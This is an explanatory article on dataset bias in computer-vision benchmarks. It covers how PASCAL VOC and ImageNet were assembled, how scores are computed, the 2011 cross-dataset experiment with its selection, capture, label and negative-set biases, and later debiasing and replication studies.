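# Dataset bias in computer-vision benchmarks: selection, capture and negative-set bias and their effect on reported results

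## What a vision benchmark stands for and what it means for one to be biased

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or where the pedestrians are in a street scene. Researchers compare computer-vision programs on benchmarks. A vision benchmark is a finite set of images with correct answers attached, together with a rule for scoring a program's answers. Its images represent the *visual world*, the much larger set of images a system would encounter in the task the benchmark stands for. For example, a car detector is meant to find cars in new images, not just in the few thousand photographs in a benchmark. *Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the images and labels in a dataset and those of the visual world it is meant to represent.

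In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that popular datasets each had a recognisable character, and that programs trained on one did badly on the others. They suspected four causes: which images get into a dataset, how people take the pictures, how annotators name what they see, and which images the dataset includes as examples without the target object.

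### How people build a benchmark

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (VOC), an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2012, is a good example because its organisers wrote down nearly every decision. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues) describes the 2007 edition. The organisers began by choosing twenty object classes, from aeroplanes to television sets. They included some because they look alike, such as cats and dogs, and others because the methods of the time struggled with them, such as chairs, which people define more by use than by shape.

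For each class, the organisers listed keywords by free association, so the list for "car" included "traffic" and "suburban". They searched the photo-sharing site flickr for these keywords and collected 500,000 images. Annotators then met at the University of Leeds and looked at 44,269 images drawn at random from this pool. They discarded images that showed none of the twenty classes or that they could not label with confidence, and in the rest they drew a box around every object of the twenty classes. This left 9,963 images with 24,640 objects. The organisers put 5,011 images into a training set, from which competitors' programs could learn, and 4,952 into a test set, whose labels they withheld until the competition closed.

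Each of these steps affects what ends up in the benchmark, sometimes by accident. Flickr listed recent photographs first and the organisers searched in January, so VOC 2007 has too many Christmas trees. The following year they added random dates to the queries. Other effects were deliberate. The organisers searched by keyword because flickr without keywords gave them mostly pictures of people at parties. Sheep and a few other classes were scarce, so towards the end the annotators kept only images that contained at least one of them, and the proportion of sheep in VOC therefore reflects how many the organisers needed.

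ImageNet, the benchmark central to the rise of deep learning after 2012, was built in much the same way at a larger scale. Its builders collected images through web searches, had at least ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, check each one, and kept those on which the workers agreed. The competition version has 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds, because the builders wanted to make the test hard by requiring fine distinctions.

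### From answers to a score

ImageNet gives each image one label, and *top-1 accuracy* is the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches that label. Many photographs show more than one thing, so the ImageNet competition used *top-5 accuracy*, which counts an image as correct if its label is among the program's five best guesses. This is still a rough measure, as an example in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) shows. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street, a list of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan counts as correct, while a list of two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong.

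VOC asks a separate question for each class (is there a sheep in this image?), and there accuracy breaks down. Only 97 of the 4,952 test images in VOC 2007 contain a sheep. A program that answered "no" every time would be right 98% of the time and would never find one. VOC therefore has each program rank all the test images by how confident it is that they contain the target, and scores the ranking by *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of images down to a given rank that do contain the target; recall is the share of all the target images that have turned up by then. Take five images, two of which contain a car, and suppose a program ranks them like this:

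| Rank | Contains a car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 4 | no | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 5 | no | 2/5 | 2/2 |

AP is the mean of the precision at the ranks where a car appears: (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, or 83 out of 100. If the program had ranked both cars first, it would have scored 100. In 2007 VOC instead averaged the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, which gives 85 for the same list. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the organisers switched in 2010 to using every point because the eleven-point version was too crude to separate weak methods.

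Much of the evidence on dataset bias consists of falls in score, which can be stated in percentage points or as percent drops. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by ImageNet's own method and ran existing models on it (a *model* is a program that has learned its task from examples). The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2% top-1 accuracy, a loss of 10.7 *percentage points*. Its *percent drop* was 13, since 10.7 is 13% of 82.9. AlexNet, the much weaker network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Its loss in percentage points was only slightly larger, at 12.5, but its percent drop was 22. Torralba and Efros report percent drops and Recht and colleagues report points, so their figures need to be converted before they can be compared.

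### The dataset's average and the world's

An image x with correct label y occurs in the visual world with frequency p_W(x,y), and the process that built the dataset produces that pair with frequency p_D(x,y). The reported score is an average over a finite sample from p_D, but the benchmark's user wants the average over p_W.

Standard statistics covers how well the sample represents p_D. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions: the model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions involves p_W, so a benchmark can meet all of them and still be badly misleading about how a model will perform in use.

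The usual way to connect the two distributions treats the dataset as a filtered version of the world:

p_D(x,y) = p_W(x,y) · s(x,y) / Z

s(x,y) is the probability that the pair gets into the dataset, and Z, the overall probability of inclusion, makes the frequencies sum to one. *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel, 2021) applies a general form of this equation, known to statisticians since the 1980s, to image collections drawn from several skewed sources.

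The way people choose a benchmark's images affects a model's score. Suppose 40% of the cars a system will encounter are in clear view and 60% are partly hidden. A model recognises 90% of the clear cars and 50% of the hidden ones. The people who build benchmark A prefer tidy pictures, while those who build benchmark B look for hard cases.

| | Share of the world | Model's accuracy | Inclusion in A | Share of A | Inclusion in B | Share of B |
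|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cars | 40% | 90% | 0.9 | 75% | 0.3 | 20% |
| Hidden cars | 60% | 50% | 0.2 | 25% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Model's score | 66% | | | 80% | | 58% |

The model's score is 14 points too high on benchmark A and 8 points too low on benchmark B, although every image in both is genuine and correctly labeled. Adding more images from the same process would not correct these errors. For example, the score on A would converge on 80.

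A skewed filter distorts a model's score only when an image's chance of inclusion is correlated with the model's chance of getting it right. The error equals the covariance of these two chances across the visual world, divided by Z. If the model did equally well on clear and hidden cars, its scores on A and B would both equal its true accuracy. The same benchmark can therefore overstate one model's accuracy while measuring another's correctly, and it can rank the two in the wrong order. A rival that recognised 70% of both kinds of car would score below the first model's 80% on benchmark A, although its accuracy in the world would be higher, at 70% against 66%.

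If someone knew s, each image's chance of being selected, they could correct for the selection by weighting each test image by 1/s. Weighting cannot make up for images that had no chance of being selected, so Clémençon and colleagues require that their sources together cover the whole target population. The example also holds the model's abilities fixed, whereas in practice the training images usually come through the same filter as the test images. A model that has seen few hidden cars will probably be worse at them, and this weakness will barely affect its score on a test set that also has few hidden cars.

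The filter equation is also limited because it can only keep or drop pairs that exist in the world. If annotators consistently give an image a label that it would not have in the world, p_W for that pair is zero and no inclusion probability can produce it. This kind of bias still makes p_D differ from p_W, but it has to be described separately.

### Biased relative to what

This assumes that p_W is well defined. Torralba and Efros concede that a bias-free representation of the visual world makes little sense without a specified observer and task, since a bird sees a very different world from a human. They choose the detection of common objects in the surroundings people typically encounter, a task that most object-recognition datasets of the time shared. Whether VOC 2007 is biased also depends on what it is meant to represent. Its organisers say that the size and position of its objects are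 representative of flickr, but the frequency of its classes is not, because they searched for particular classes such as sheep. Flickr itself has many holiday and birthday photos, so it is a poor sample of what a delivery robot would see.

Even when the task is settled, a dataset's bias is hard to measure directly. The dataset would have to be compared with the visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset that could also be biased. Torralba and Efros call this "not a viable option" and rely on indirect checks. The problem is worst when the world to be represented is as loosely defined as "typical surroundings", whereas someone who wants to read number plates at one particular car park can take a random sample of its footage.

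### What dataset bias is not

In most public discussion of AI, "bias" means unfair treatment of groups of people, which overlaps with dataset bias, where a dataset misrepresents what it stands for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes biased benchmarks as instruments calibrated to the wrong distribution, and cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Large public face databases consist mostly of celebrities, so they misrepresent the population by ethnicity and gender. But a dataset with too many Christmas trees is biased without being unfair to anyone, and a dataset that sampled an unequal society faithfully would have no dataset bias, whatever a model learned from it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) also distinguishes dataset bias from algorithmic bias, the errors of an imperfect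 model. A model that made no mistakes on a biased dataset would still reproduce the dataset's bias.

Labelling mistakes count as dataset bias only when they lean one way, as they would if annotators labelled every wolf in a garden a dog. Random mistakes make every model's score less precise without favouring any kind of image. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and that 6% are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use for testing. Tsipras et al. (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that a noisy collection process can systematically misalign a benchmark with the task it stands for.

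Overfitting to a reused test set is easily confused with dataset bias, because it also makes scores look better than they should. When hundreds of teams try variants on the same test images and keep what works, their models come to suit those particular images. Torralba and Efros call this "creeping overfitting". The VOC organisers saw it in 2005, when they released the test labels and some competitors tried many settings and reported only the best. Recht and colleagues built new test sets partly to see how much of ImageNet's progress came from such overfitting. They split the fall in scores into an adaptivity gap (the effect of tuning on the old test images), a distribution gap (a systematic difference between the old images and the new) and random sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error could account for about one point either way, but scores fell by 11 to 14 points. If tuning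 had caused the fall, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older models, as each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would not detect a penalty that was the same for every model, but the distribution gap remains the more likely explanation.

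Their study also contains an example of bias in the statistician's sense, where a procedure for estimating a quantity gives the wrong answer on average. To make the new images match the old, they used the share of Mechanical Turk workers who accepted each image as an example of its class, which is a noisy measurement with about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that this noise had biased the sampling of the new images. After correction, the 1.1 was no longer clearly different from 1, which still shows no sign of harm from reuse. The correction was possible because the quantity had a definition and the noise followed a simple model, and dataset bias seldom meets either condition.

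### Datasets before 2011

In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006), Ponce, Berg and colleagues criticised Caltech-101, a collection of 101 object classes that had become the standard test. Its objects are centred and similar in size and pose, so many classes are recognisable even in a blurred average of all their images. Recognition rates on it had risen from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but they doubted that this reflected better models of what objects look like, because the three leading methods scored nearly the same while representing objects in entirely different ways. Even a crude comparison of shrunken grey images scored 16%.

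Torralba and Efros describe the history of vision datasets as a series of reactions to what came before. Lena, a picture scanned from *Playboy* in 1972, was a relief from dull laboratory test images. COIL-100, a set of photographs of a hundred household objects against black, was a reaction to the field's reliance on hand-built models of a few simple shapes. The Corel collection's professional photographs brought back complicated backgrounds, and Caltech-101 used whatever images Google returned, in reaction to Corel's polish. MSRC and LabelMe contained scenes with many objects instead of one in the centre. PASCAL VOC was a response to lax training and testing practices, while ImageNet, Tiny Images and SUN09 were responses to the small size of earlier datasets. Torralba and Efros conclude that each new dataset turned out to have "much the same biases, though differently manifested". Yet hardly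 anyone had published the obvious check of training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on another.

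## The 2011 cross-dataset experiment and the four kinds of bias it named

Torralba and Efros ran this check on six datasets then in use: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. All six had boxes drawn around objects and included cars and people, so "car" and "person" became the two targets. If the datasets were fair samples of one visual world, the choice of training set should hardly matter.

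### The design and the scores

The models had two tasks. In *classification*, a model ranks whole images by how likely they are to contain a car (or a person). In *detection*, it ranks boxes cut out of images in the same way. One photograph yields a great many boxes with no car in them, so detection has far more *negatives* (examples without the target) for each *positive* (an example with it), and the negatives are more varied.

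Both models were standard before neural networks took over. The classifier matched small patches of an image to a fixed vocabulary of typical patches and counted how often each type occurred. It passed the counts to a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates positives from negatives by the widest margin. The detector recorded the direction of the edges in each part of a box, a description known as HOG, and passed it to a simpler SVM with a flat boundary.

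| | Training positives | Training negatives | Test positives | Test negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 500 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Detection | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 |

The training numbers were the largest that the smallest datasets allowed. Torralba and Efros ran each test 20 times and averaged the results. Because they used samples of equal size instead of each dataset's official rules, their scores do not compare with published ones, and only the differences between them matter. These are the AP scores for car classification, with each model's score on its *native* test set (held-out images from the dataset it was trained on) in bold:

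| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** |

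A model that ranked the images at random would score about 5, since 50 of the 1,050 test images contain a car. The MSRC model scored 68.4 on MSRC but 9.3 on SUN09, which is not far from guessing. Across the whole table, models averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others, a 48% drop. Torralba and Efros remark that a drop this large would take the PASCAL competition's winner down to the level of the worst entries.

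The other three tasks went the same way:

| Task | Native tests | Other tests | Percent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

The 2011 paper gives 48% for car detection, which must be an error, since 27.6 is 38% of 72.4. The published scores are averages over 20 runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied, and a detection test had only ten positives, so differences of a point or two mean little. The overall drops are much too large for this to matter.

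### Reading across and reading down

Each row of the table keeps the same training set and varies the test set. Torralba and Efros compute the percent drop along each row, from a model's score on its own dataset to its average score on the other five. PASCAL does very well by this measure. Its car classifier scored 35.2 on PASCAL and averaged 32.6 on the others, a drop of only 7%. Its person classifier scored higher on the other datasets (27.1 on average) than on PASCAL (20.7), a drop of minus 31%.

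The PASCAL person classifier scored between 11.1 and 13.6 on SUN09, LabelMe and ImageNet, all well below its native score. It scored 48.3 on Caltech-101 and 50.5 on MSRC, where finding people was easy, since models trained on those datasets scored 99.6 and 78.4 on their own test sets. These two easy tests raised the average, so the average doesn't show that PASCAL prepares a classifier better for other datasets' photographs than for its own. Percent drop along a row therefore depends both on how well the training set generalises and on how hard its own test set is compared with the rest, and a dataset can have a small drop just because its test images are difficult.

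Reading down a column avoids this, because the test images stay the same and only the training set changes. On PASCAL's cars, the PASCAL model scored 35.2, and the models from the other five datasets averaged 22.7, a drop of 36%. The two readings can differ a great deal:

| Dataset | Native score | Trained here, tested elsewhere | Trained elsewhere, tested here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 (−30%) | 10.6 (−62%) |
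| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 (−28%) | 28.5 (−16%) |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 (−7%) | 22.7 (−36%) |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 (−40%) | 29.4 (−49%) |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 (−73%) | 39.4 (−59%) |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 (−61%) | 34.1 (−50%) |

The column reading better suits someone with a particular use in mind, who wants to know how much they lose by training on images from elsewhere. It has its own weakness, because the average depends on which outside datasets are included. On PASCAL, a car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 19.5, while one trained on PASCAL itself scored 35.2. A classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, so someone free to choose the outside dataset would have lost nothing.

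Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, object to percent drop for a different reason. A drop of 75% from a native score of 100 means something quite different from a drop of 75% from a score of 25, and the percentage hides which one it was. They propose a cross-dataset measure, CD, that uses the difference in points:

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(native − others)/100))

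A CD of 0.5 means no gap, and higher values mean more bias. The gap cannot exceed 100 points, so CD always falls between 0.27 and 0.73, and most results are close to 0.5. Tommasi and colleagues nevertheless describe the scale as running from 0 to 1.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In one of their tests, models learned 40 classes from Caltech-256, the successor of Caltech-101. With hand-designed image features, the native score was 25.2 and the average on ImageNet and SUN was 12.2. With features from a neural network, these scores rose to 73.2 and 38.1. Percent drop improved from 51.5 to 47.9, while CD worsened from 0.53 to 0.58. Yet the average score on ImageNet and SUN had tripled, which would matter more to anyone who had to recognise objects in those photographs. CD also compares a native score with an average over other test sets, so it has the same problem as the rows.

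The same difficulty arises in recent work. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) examines facial-expression datasets by training on all but one and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. It acknowledges that part of the resulting gap may come from some expressions being harder to recognise than others.

### Four suspected causes

Torralba and Efros found the falls surprising because most of the datasets came from the same source, the internet. They suggested four likely causes.

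- *Selection bias* comes from which images get into a dataset. Some collections favour street scenes, others nature scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
- *Capture bias* comes from how people took the pictures, as photographers tend to show a given object in similar ways.
- *Category or label bias* comes from poorly defined classes, and from annotators who give the same thing different names.
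- *Negative set bias* comes from an unrepresentative or insufficient sample of what the target is not, which can leave a model overconfident.

The MSRC classifier may have failed on SUN09 because it was trained on different kinds of scene, because SUN09's cars are smaller and partly hidden, because the annotators disagreed about what to call a car, or because SUN09 contains things that look like cars and MSRC does not. Each would produce the same low score, so the table does not show which was responsible. A bias common to all six datasets would not show up at all, since a model could rely on it in every one. Torralba and Efros say this may be true of capture bias, as photographers may frame things alike whichever dataset their pictures end up in. They ran a separate experiment only for negative set bias, testing detectors against negatives pooled from all six datasets.

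### Category or label bias

Label bias changes the label an image gets in a dataset, whereas selection changes how often the image occurs. In the notation of the previous section, p_D(y|x), the frequency with which the dataset attaches label y to image x, differs from p_W(y|x). This difference can change a model's score even if its behaviour stays the same. In the earlier list of five images, a program ranked a car first, something else second and another car third, and scored 83. If the second image shows a van and the annotators of another dataset count vans as cars, the same ranking scores 100 there.

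Merging datasets can reveal several kinds of disagreement between annotators. Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014), in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*, tried to align the classes of twelve object datasets. Some labels differed only in wording, such as "bike" and "bicycle". Others used the same word for different things. "Bat" usually meant the animal, but in SUN it meant a baseball or badminton bat, and "saddle" meant a horse's saddle in Caltech-256 and a bicycle's in SUN. ImageNet treated tennis shoes and sneakers as one class, while Caltech-256 treated them as two. They also found two snowboards labelled as skateboards in SUN.

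Datasets also differ in how finely they divide objects into classes. COCO, a widely used detection dataset, has a single class for cars, while the larger Objects365 has separate classes for cars, SUVs, sedans and sports cars (*Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, 2025). Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, compare three datasets of street scenes for driverless cars. The "vehicle" class in one of them, Waymo, covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. The three also differ in how they draw boxes. Cityscapes has one box for a cyclist and another for the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages put both in one box, under different class names. A detector trained on Waymo would draw one box where Cityscapes has two, and would score lower on Cityscapes even if it had found the cyclist.

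Label bias also exists inside a single dataset, where it is harder to notice because the training and test images often share it. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) trace much of ImageNet's label bias to how its builders collected labels. They took class definitions from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and asked workers whether an image showed a proposed class, without showing them the alternatives. As a result, ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. It also has separate "sunglasses" and "sunglass" classes. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses.

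Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, on some of these classes. It classified 35.8% of the "laptop" images as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. Of the "notebook" images, it classified 65.8% as notebooks and 17.2% as laptops. The two words now mean the same thing, so a model can score higher on these classes only by learning which kinds of photograph ImageNet puts under each word. Learning this doesn't make the model better at recognising computers.

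In the "tiger cat" class, which is supposed to contain striped domestic cats, OpenCLIP labelled 23.8% of the training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues accept as a fair estimate of the true share. What a label covers can also differ between the training and test images of the same dataset. In ImageNet's "canoe" class, most of the training images show canoes and many show kayaks, but all of the validation images show kayaks.

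For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists reviewed ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with another class. They judged over 12% of the images to be mislabeled, and in some classes over 90%.

Correcting the labels is hard because the people who correct them also need definitions of the classes. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts to recheck ImageNet's validation set. They found that 57.2% of the images had been reviewed in more than one study, but all the reviewers agreed on only 33% of the set. The original label was correct for 94% of those images, so the disputes are concentrated where the classes are unclear.

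In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built a modern version of the 2011 grid with a neural-network detector and four datasets, COCO, Objects365, Cityscapes and the driving dataset BDD100K. They scored each model in two ways. The strict method counted only class names that the two datasets shared. The lenient method converted each predicted name to the closest name in the test dataset, as measured by a language-and-image model. Lenient scoring improved results in every pairing but recovered only a small part of the cross-dataset loss, so differences in class names were a real but minor cause of the loss for these datasets.

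Converting class names does not resolve disagreements over how to draw boxes, however. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) describes a detector trained separately on two collections of vine photographs, using only the two diseases they had in common, downy mildew and powdery mildew. Each version worked on its own collection but failed almost completely on the other, even though the class names matched. The study suggests that each version had learned its collection's backgrounds and its conventions for drawing boxes, such as their size and where a patch of disease ends, but the test does not separate the two effects.

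Since the early 2020s some researchers have tried to translate labels instead of relabelling by hand. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) defined the task as converting one dataset's boxes to another's annotation style. Kennerley and colleagues convert class names and boxes together. They train one detector per dataset, use each detector to label the other datasets' images in its own dataset's style, and then train another model to reconcile these predictions with the human labels. Detectors trained on the converted data scored up to 4.8 AP points higher than alternatives that also used the extra images.

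### What a borrowed image is worth

Someone who wants a better car detector for PASCAL can collect more PASCAL images or borrow from another dataset. Torralba and Efros asked how many borrowed images it takes to replace a native one, and called the answer the *market value* of a sample. Let AP_ij(n) be the score on dataset j of a model trained on n examples from dataset i. The value α of one example from i, on the market of j, is the number that satisfies

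AP_jj(n) = AP_ij(n/α)

If α is 0.5, it takes 2n borrowed examples to match n native ones. Changing n to n/α shifts a curve sideways on a graph of score against the logarithm of the number of training examples, so Torralba and Efros estimated α by finding the shift that best aligned the borrowed curve with the native one. This assumes that α is the same for any number of examples.

| One car from | On SUN09 | On LabelMe | On PASCAL | On ImageNet | On Caltech-101 |
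|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0 |
| LabelMe | 0.41 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0 |
| PASCAL | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

For training a car detector tested on PASCAL, a LabelMe car is worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car. PASCAL VOC 2007 had 1,250 car examples for training, and Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest improvement, perhaps 10 points of AP, would take ten times as many, or 12,500. Reaching that level with LabelMe cars alone would take 12,500 / 0.26, about 48,000, which they round to 50,000. Keeping the original 1,250 PASCAL cars would reduce the number of LabelMe cars needed by fewer than 5,000. They also measured the value of adding data from other datasets after using all the native data, and found that it quickly approached the same values.

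The large number of examples needed has two causes. The factor of ten would apply even to perfect data, because the error, 1 − AP, fell only as a small power of the number of examples. Dataset bias accounts for the remaining factor of nearly four.

No outside sample was worth more than a native one. Torralba and Efros attribute this to the strength of the biases, since nothing in theory requires it. They concluded that the datasets of the day, as training data for real use, were "better than nothing, but not by much". The individual values are less reliable than the overall pattern. When all the detectors were trained on 100 cars, the one trained on ImageNet beat the one trained on SUN09 on PASCAL, by 46.9 to 42.2, yet the table of market values lists a SUN09 car at 0.72 there and an ImageNet car at 0.40. The values also depend on the learning algorithm, and these come from a 2011 detector.

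### Bad data or weak algorithms

That dependence allows another explanation of the whole experiment, which Torralba and Efros raise themselves. Perhaps the datasets are fine, and the programs are so poor that they rely on accidental features of their training images. People learn to see in a limited environment with many local biases, yet they cope well in new places. Torralba and Efros accept part of this explanation but think the data is also to blame. If the only "cars" in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no sensible algorithm could work out that a family car seen from the side is also a car.

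If the algorithms cause the gap, better ones should close it on the same data, but if the data is the cause, only more varied images or knowledge of the target will help. Researchers found evidence on both explanations in the following years.

In 2012, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, treated each dataset as a biased sample of a common visual world and tried to subtract the bias inside the algorithm. Torralba and Efros were among the co-authors. A linear classifier consists of a list of weights w, one for each measured feature of an image. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "car". Khosla and colleagues gave each dataset i its own weights, made of two parts:

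w_i = w_vw + Δ_i

The *visual world* weights w_vw are common to all the datasets, and Δ_i holds the peculiarities of dataset i. Training finds all of them together by minimising

½‖w_vw‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁ · (errors of w_vw on all images) + C₂ · (errors of each w_i on its own dataset's images)

The first two terms keep the weights small. The third favors common weights that work on all the datasets, and the fourth allows each dataset its own adjustments, Δ_i. The setting λ controls how much the datasets may differ. A very large λ shrinks the Δ_i to zero, leaving a single classifier for all the datasets, while a λ of zero puts no limit on the adjustments. On a new dataset, the classifier uses only w_vw.

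They tested this on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, with five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. The car classification results on datasets that the model had seen in training show the problem and how far the method solves it:

| Classifier for cars | Mean AP on the four test sets |
|---|---|
| A separate SVM for each dataset | 74.3 |
| One SVM trained on all four datasets together | 69.9 |
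| Common weights w_vw | 70.9 |
| Each dataset's own weights w_i | 74.2 |

Pooling the data lowered performance by 4.4 points compared with training on each dataset alone, although the pool included every test set's own training images. The common weights recovered one of those points. Performance on an unseen dataset matters more, so Khosla and colleagues left out each dataset in turn and trained on the other three. The common weights beat plain pooling in 24 of 25 comparisons, by 2.8 points of mean AP in classification and 0.7 in detection. These gains are consistent but small compared with the 20-to-28-point gap between native and other tests in 2011.

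Tommasi and colleagues retested Khosla's method in 2015 with features from the neural network AlexNet, which turned each image into 4,096 numbers for a linear classifier to learn from. The method mostly beat plain pooling with older hand-designed features, as before, but mostly did worse than pooling with the neural features. Tommasi and colleagues suspect that such detailed features record more of each dataset's peculiarities, which leaves less in common for the method to find.

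The better features closed some gaps, depending on the class. ETH80 contains photographs of toys against a blue background, while MSRCORID, a Microsoft collection, contains photographs of real objects. A car classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 9.7 on ETH80's toy cars with the old features and 93.8 with the neural ones. For cows, the score rose only from 2.4 to 10.4, which Tommasi and colleagues attribute to cows bending and varying more than cars do. The weakness of 2011's algorithms therefore explains only some of the 2011 results.

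They also tried training on unfiltered results from the Bing search engine and testing on Caltech-256 and SUN. Methods that selected or grouped the most suitable training images did no better than training on all of them. A simpler procedure, self-labelling, did help. The classifier labels images from the target dataset, adds the ones it is most confident about to its training set, and repeats this ten times. It needs no human labels, but it needs images from the setting where the model will be used.

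Khosla's four datasets became VLCS, a standard test for methods that aim to work on unseen datasets. It has 10,729 images in five classes (*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2021). For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare such methods under equal conditions on VLCS and six other collections. Plain pooling, with a large network and standard techniques such as random cropping, matched or beat the special methods. On VLCS it averaged 77.4% accuracy on the dataset left out, against 75.9% for the best earlier result they cite. In a later comparison in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023), thirteen correction methods scored between 76.7% and 78.8%, and plain pooling scored 77.5%. Some methods did better, such as the one introduced in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, which reached 81.8%, but researchers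 mostly gained more from a better network than from a correction for dataset bias.

Khosla's split has done better where people know what form the bias takes. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) predict where people look in a picture, using five datasets of recorded eye movements. They measure a model's predictive gain over a baseline that uses only where people tend to look in pictures, regardless of content. A model trained on one dataset lost over 40% of this gain on another, and training on the other four datasets together still left 58% of that gap. Kümmerer and colleagues then added to the model's 26,460 shared parameters fewer than 20 for each dataset, representing things that plausibly differ between eye-tracking experiments, such as how strongly viewers favour the centre and how widely their gaze scatters around an object. Adjusting only these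 to the new dataset closed 76% of the remaining gap, and 50 images were nearly enough to do it. Like self-labelling, this method needed a sample from the target dataset.

### The same grid with web-scale datasets

The datasets of 2011 were small, and several consisted of carefully chosen pictures. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with collections, some of over a billion images, built to train general-purpose models. They used YFCC (from Flickr), CC (from the wider web), WIT (from Wikipedia), DataComp and LAION (both from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages), and the full ImageNet.

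These datasets have no common set of labels, so they can't be compared on a shared category such as "car". Liu and He instead used MoCo v3, a form of *contrastive learning*, which needs no labels. The model must match two altered versions of the same image among versions of other images. The score is a loss, so lower is better. In this table, each row is a test set and each column is a training set, the reverse of the 2011 table above.

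| Tested on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | All six mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **1.761** | 1.971 | 2.216 | 1.969 | 2.332 | 1.941 | 1.940 |
| CC | 2.202 | **1.759** | 1.891 | 2.059 | 1.902 | 2.077 | 1.841 |
| DataComp | 2.668 | 1.885 | **1.772** | 2.238 | 1.787 | 2.040 | 1.822 |
| WIT | 2.083 | 2.012 | 2.161 | **1.742** | 2.236 | 2.157 | 1.915 |
| LAION | 2.764 | 1.874 | 1.801 | 2.288 | **1.779** | 2.233 | 1.847 |
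| ImageNet | 2.026 | 1.970 | 2.023 | 2.004 | 2.097 | **1.742** | 1.860 |
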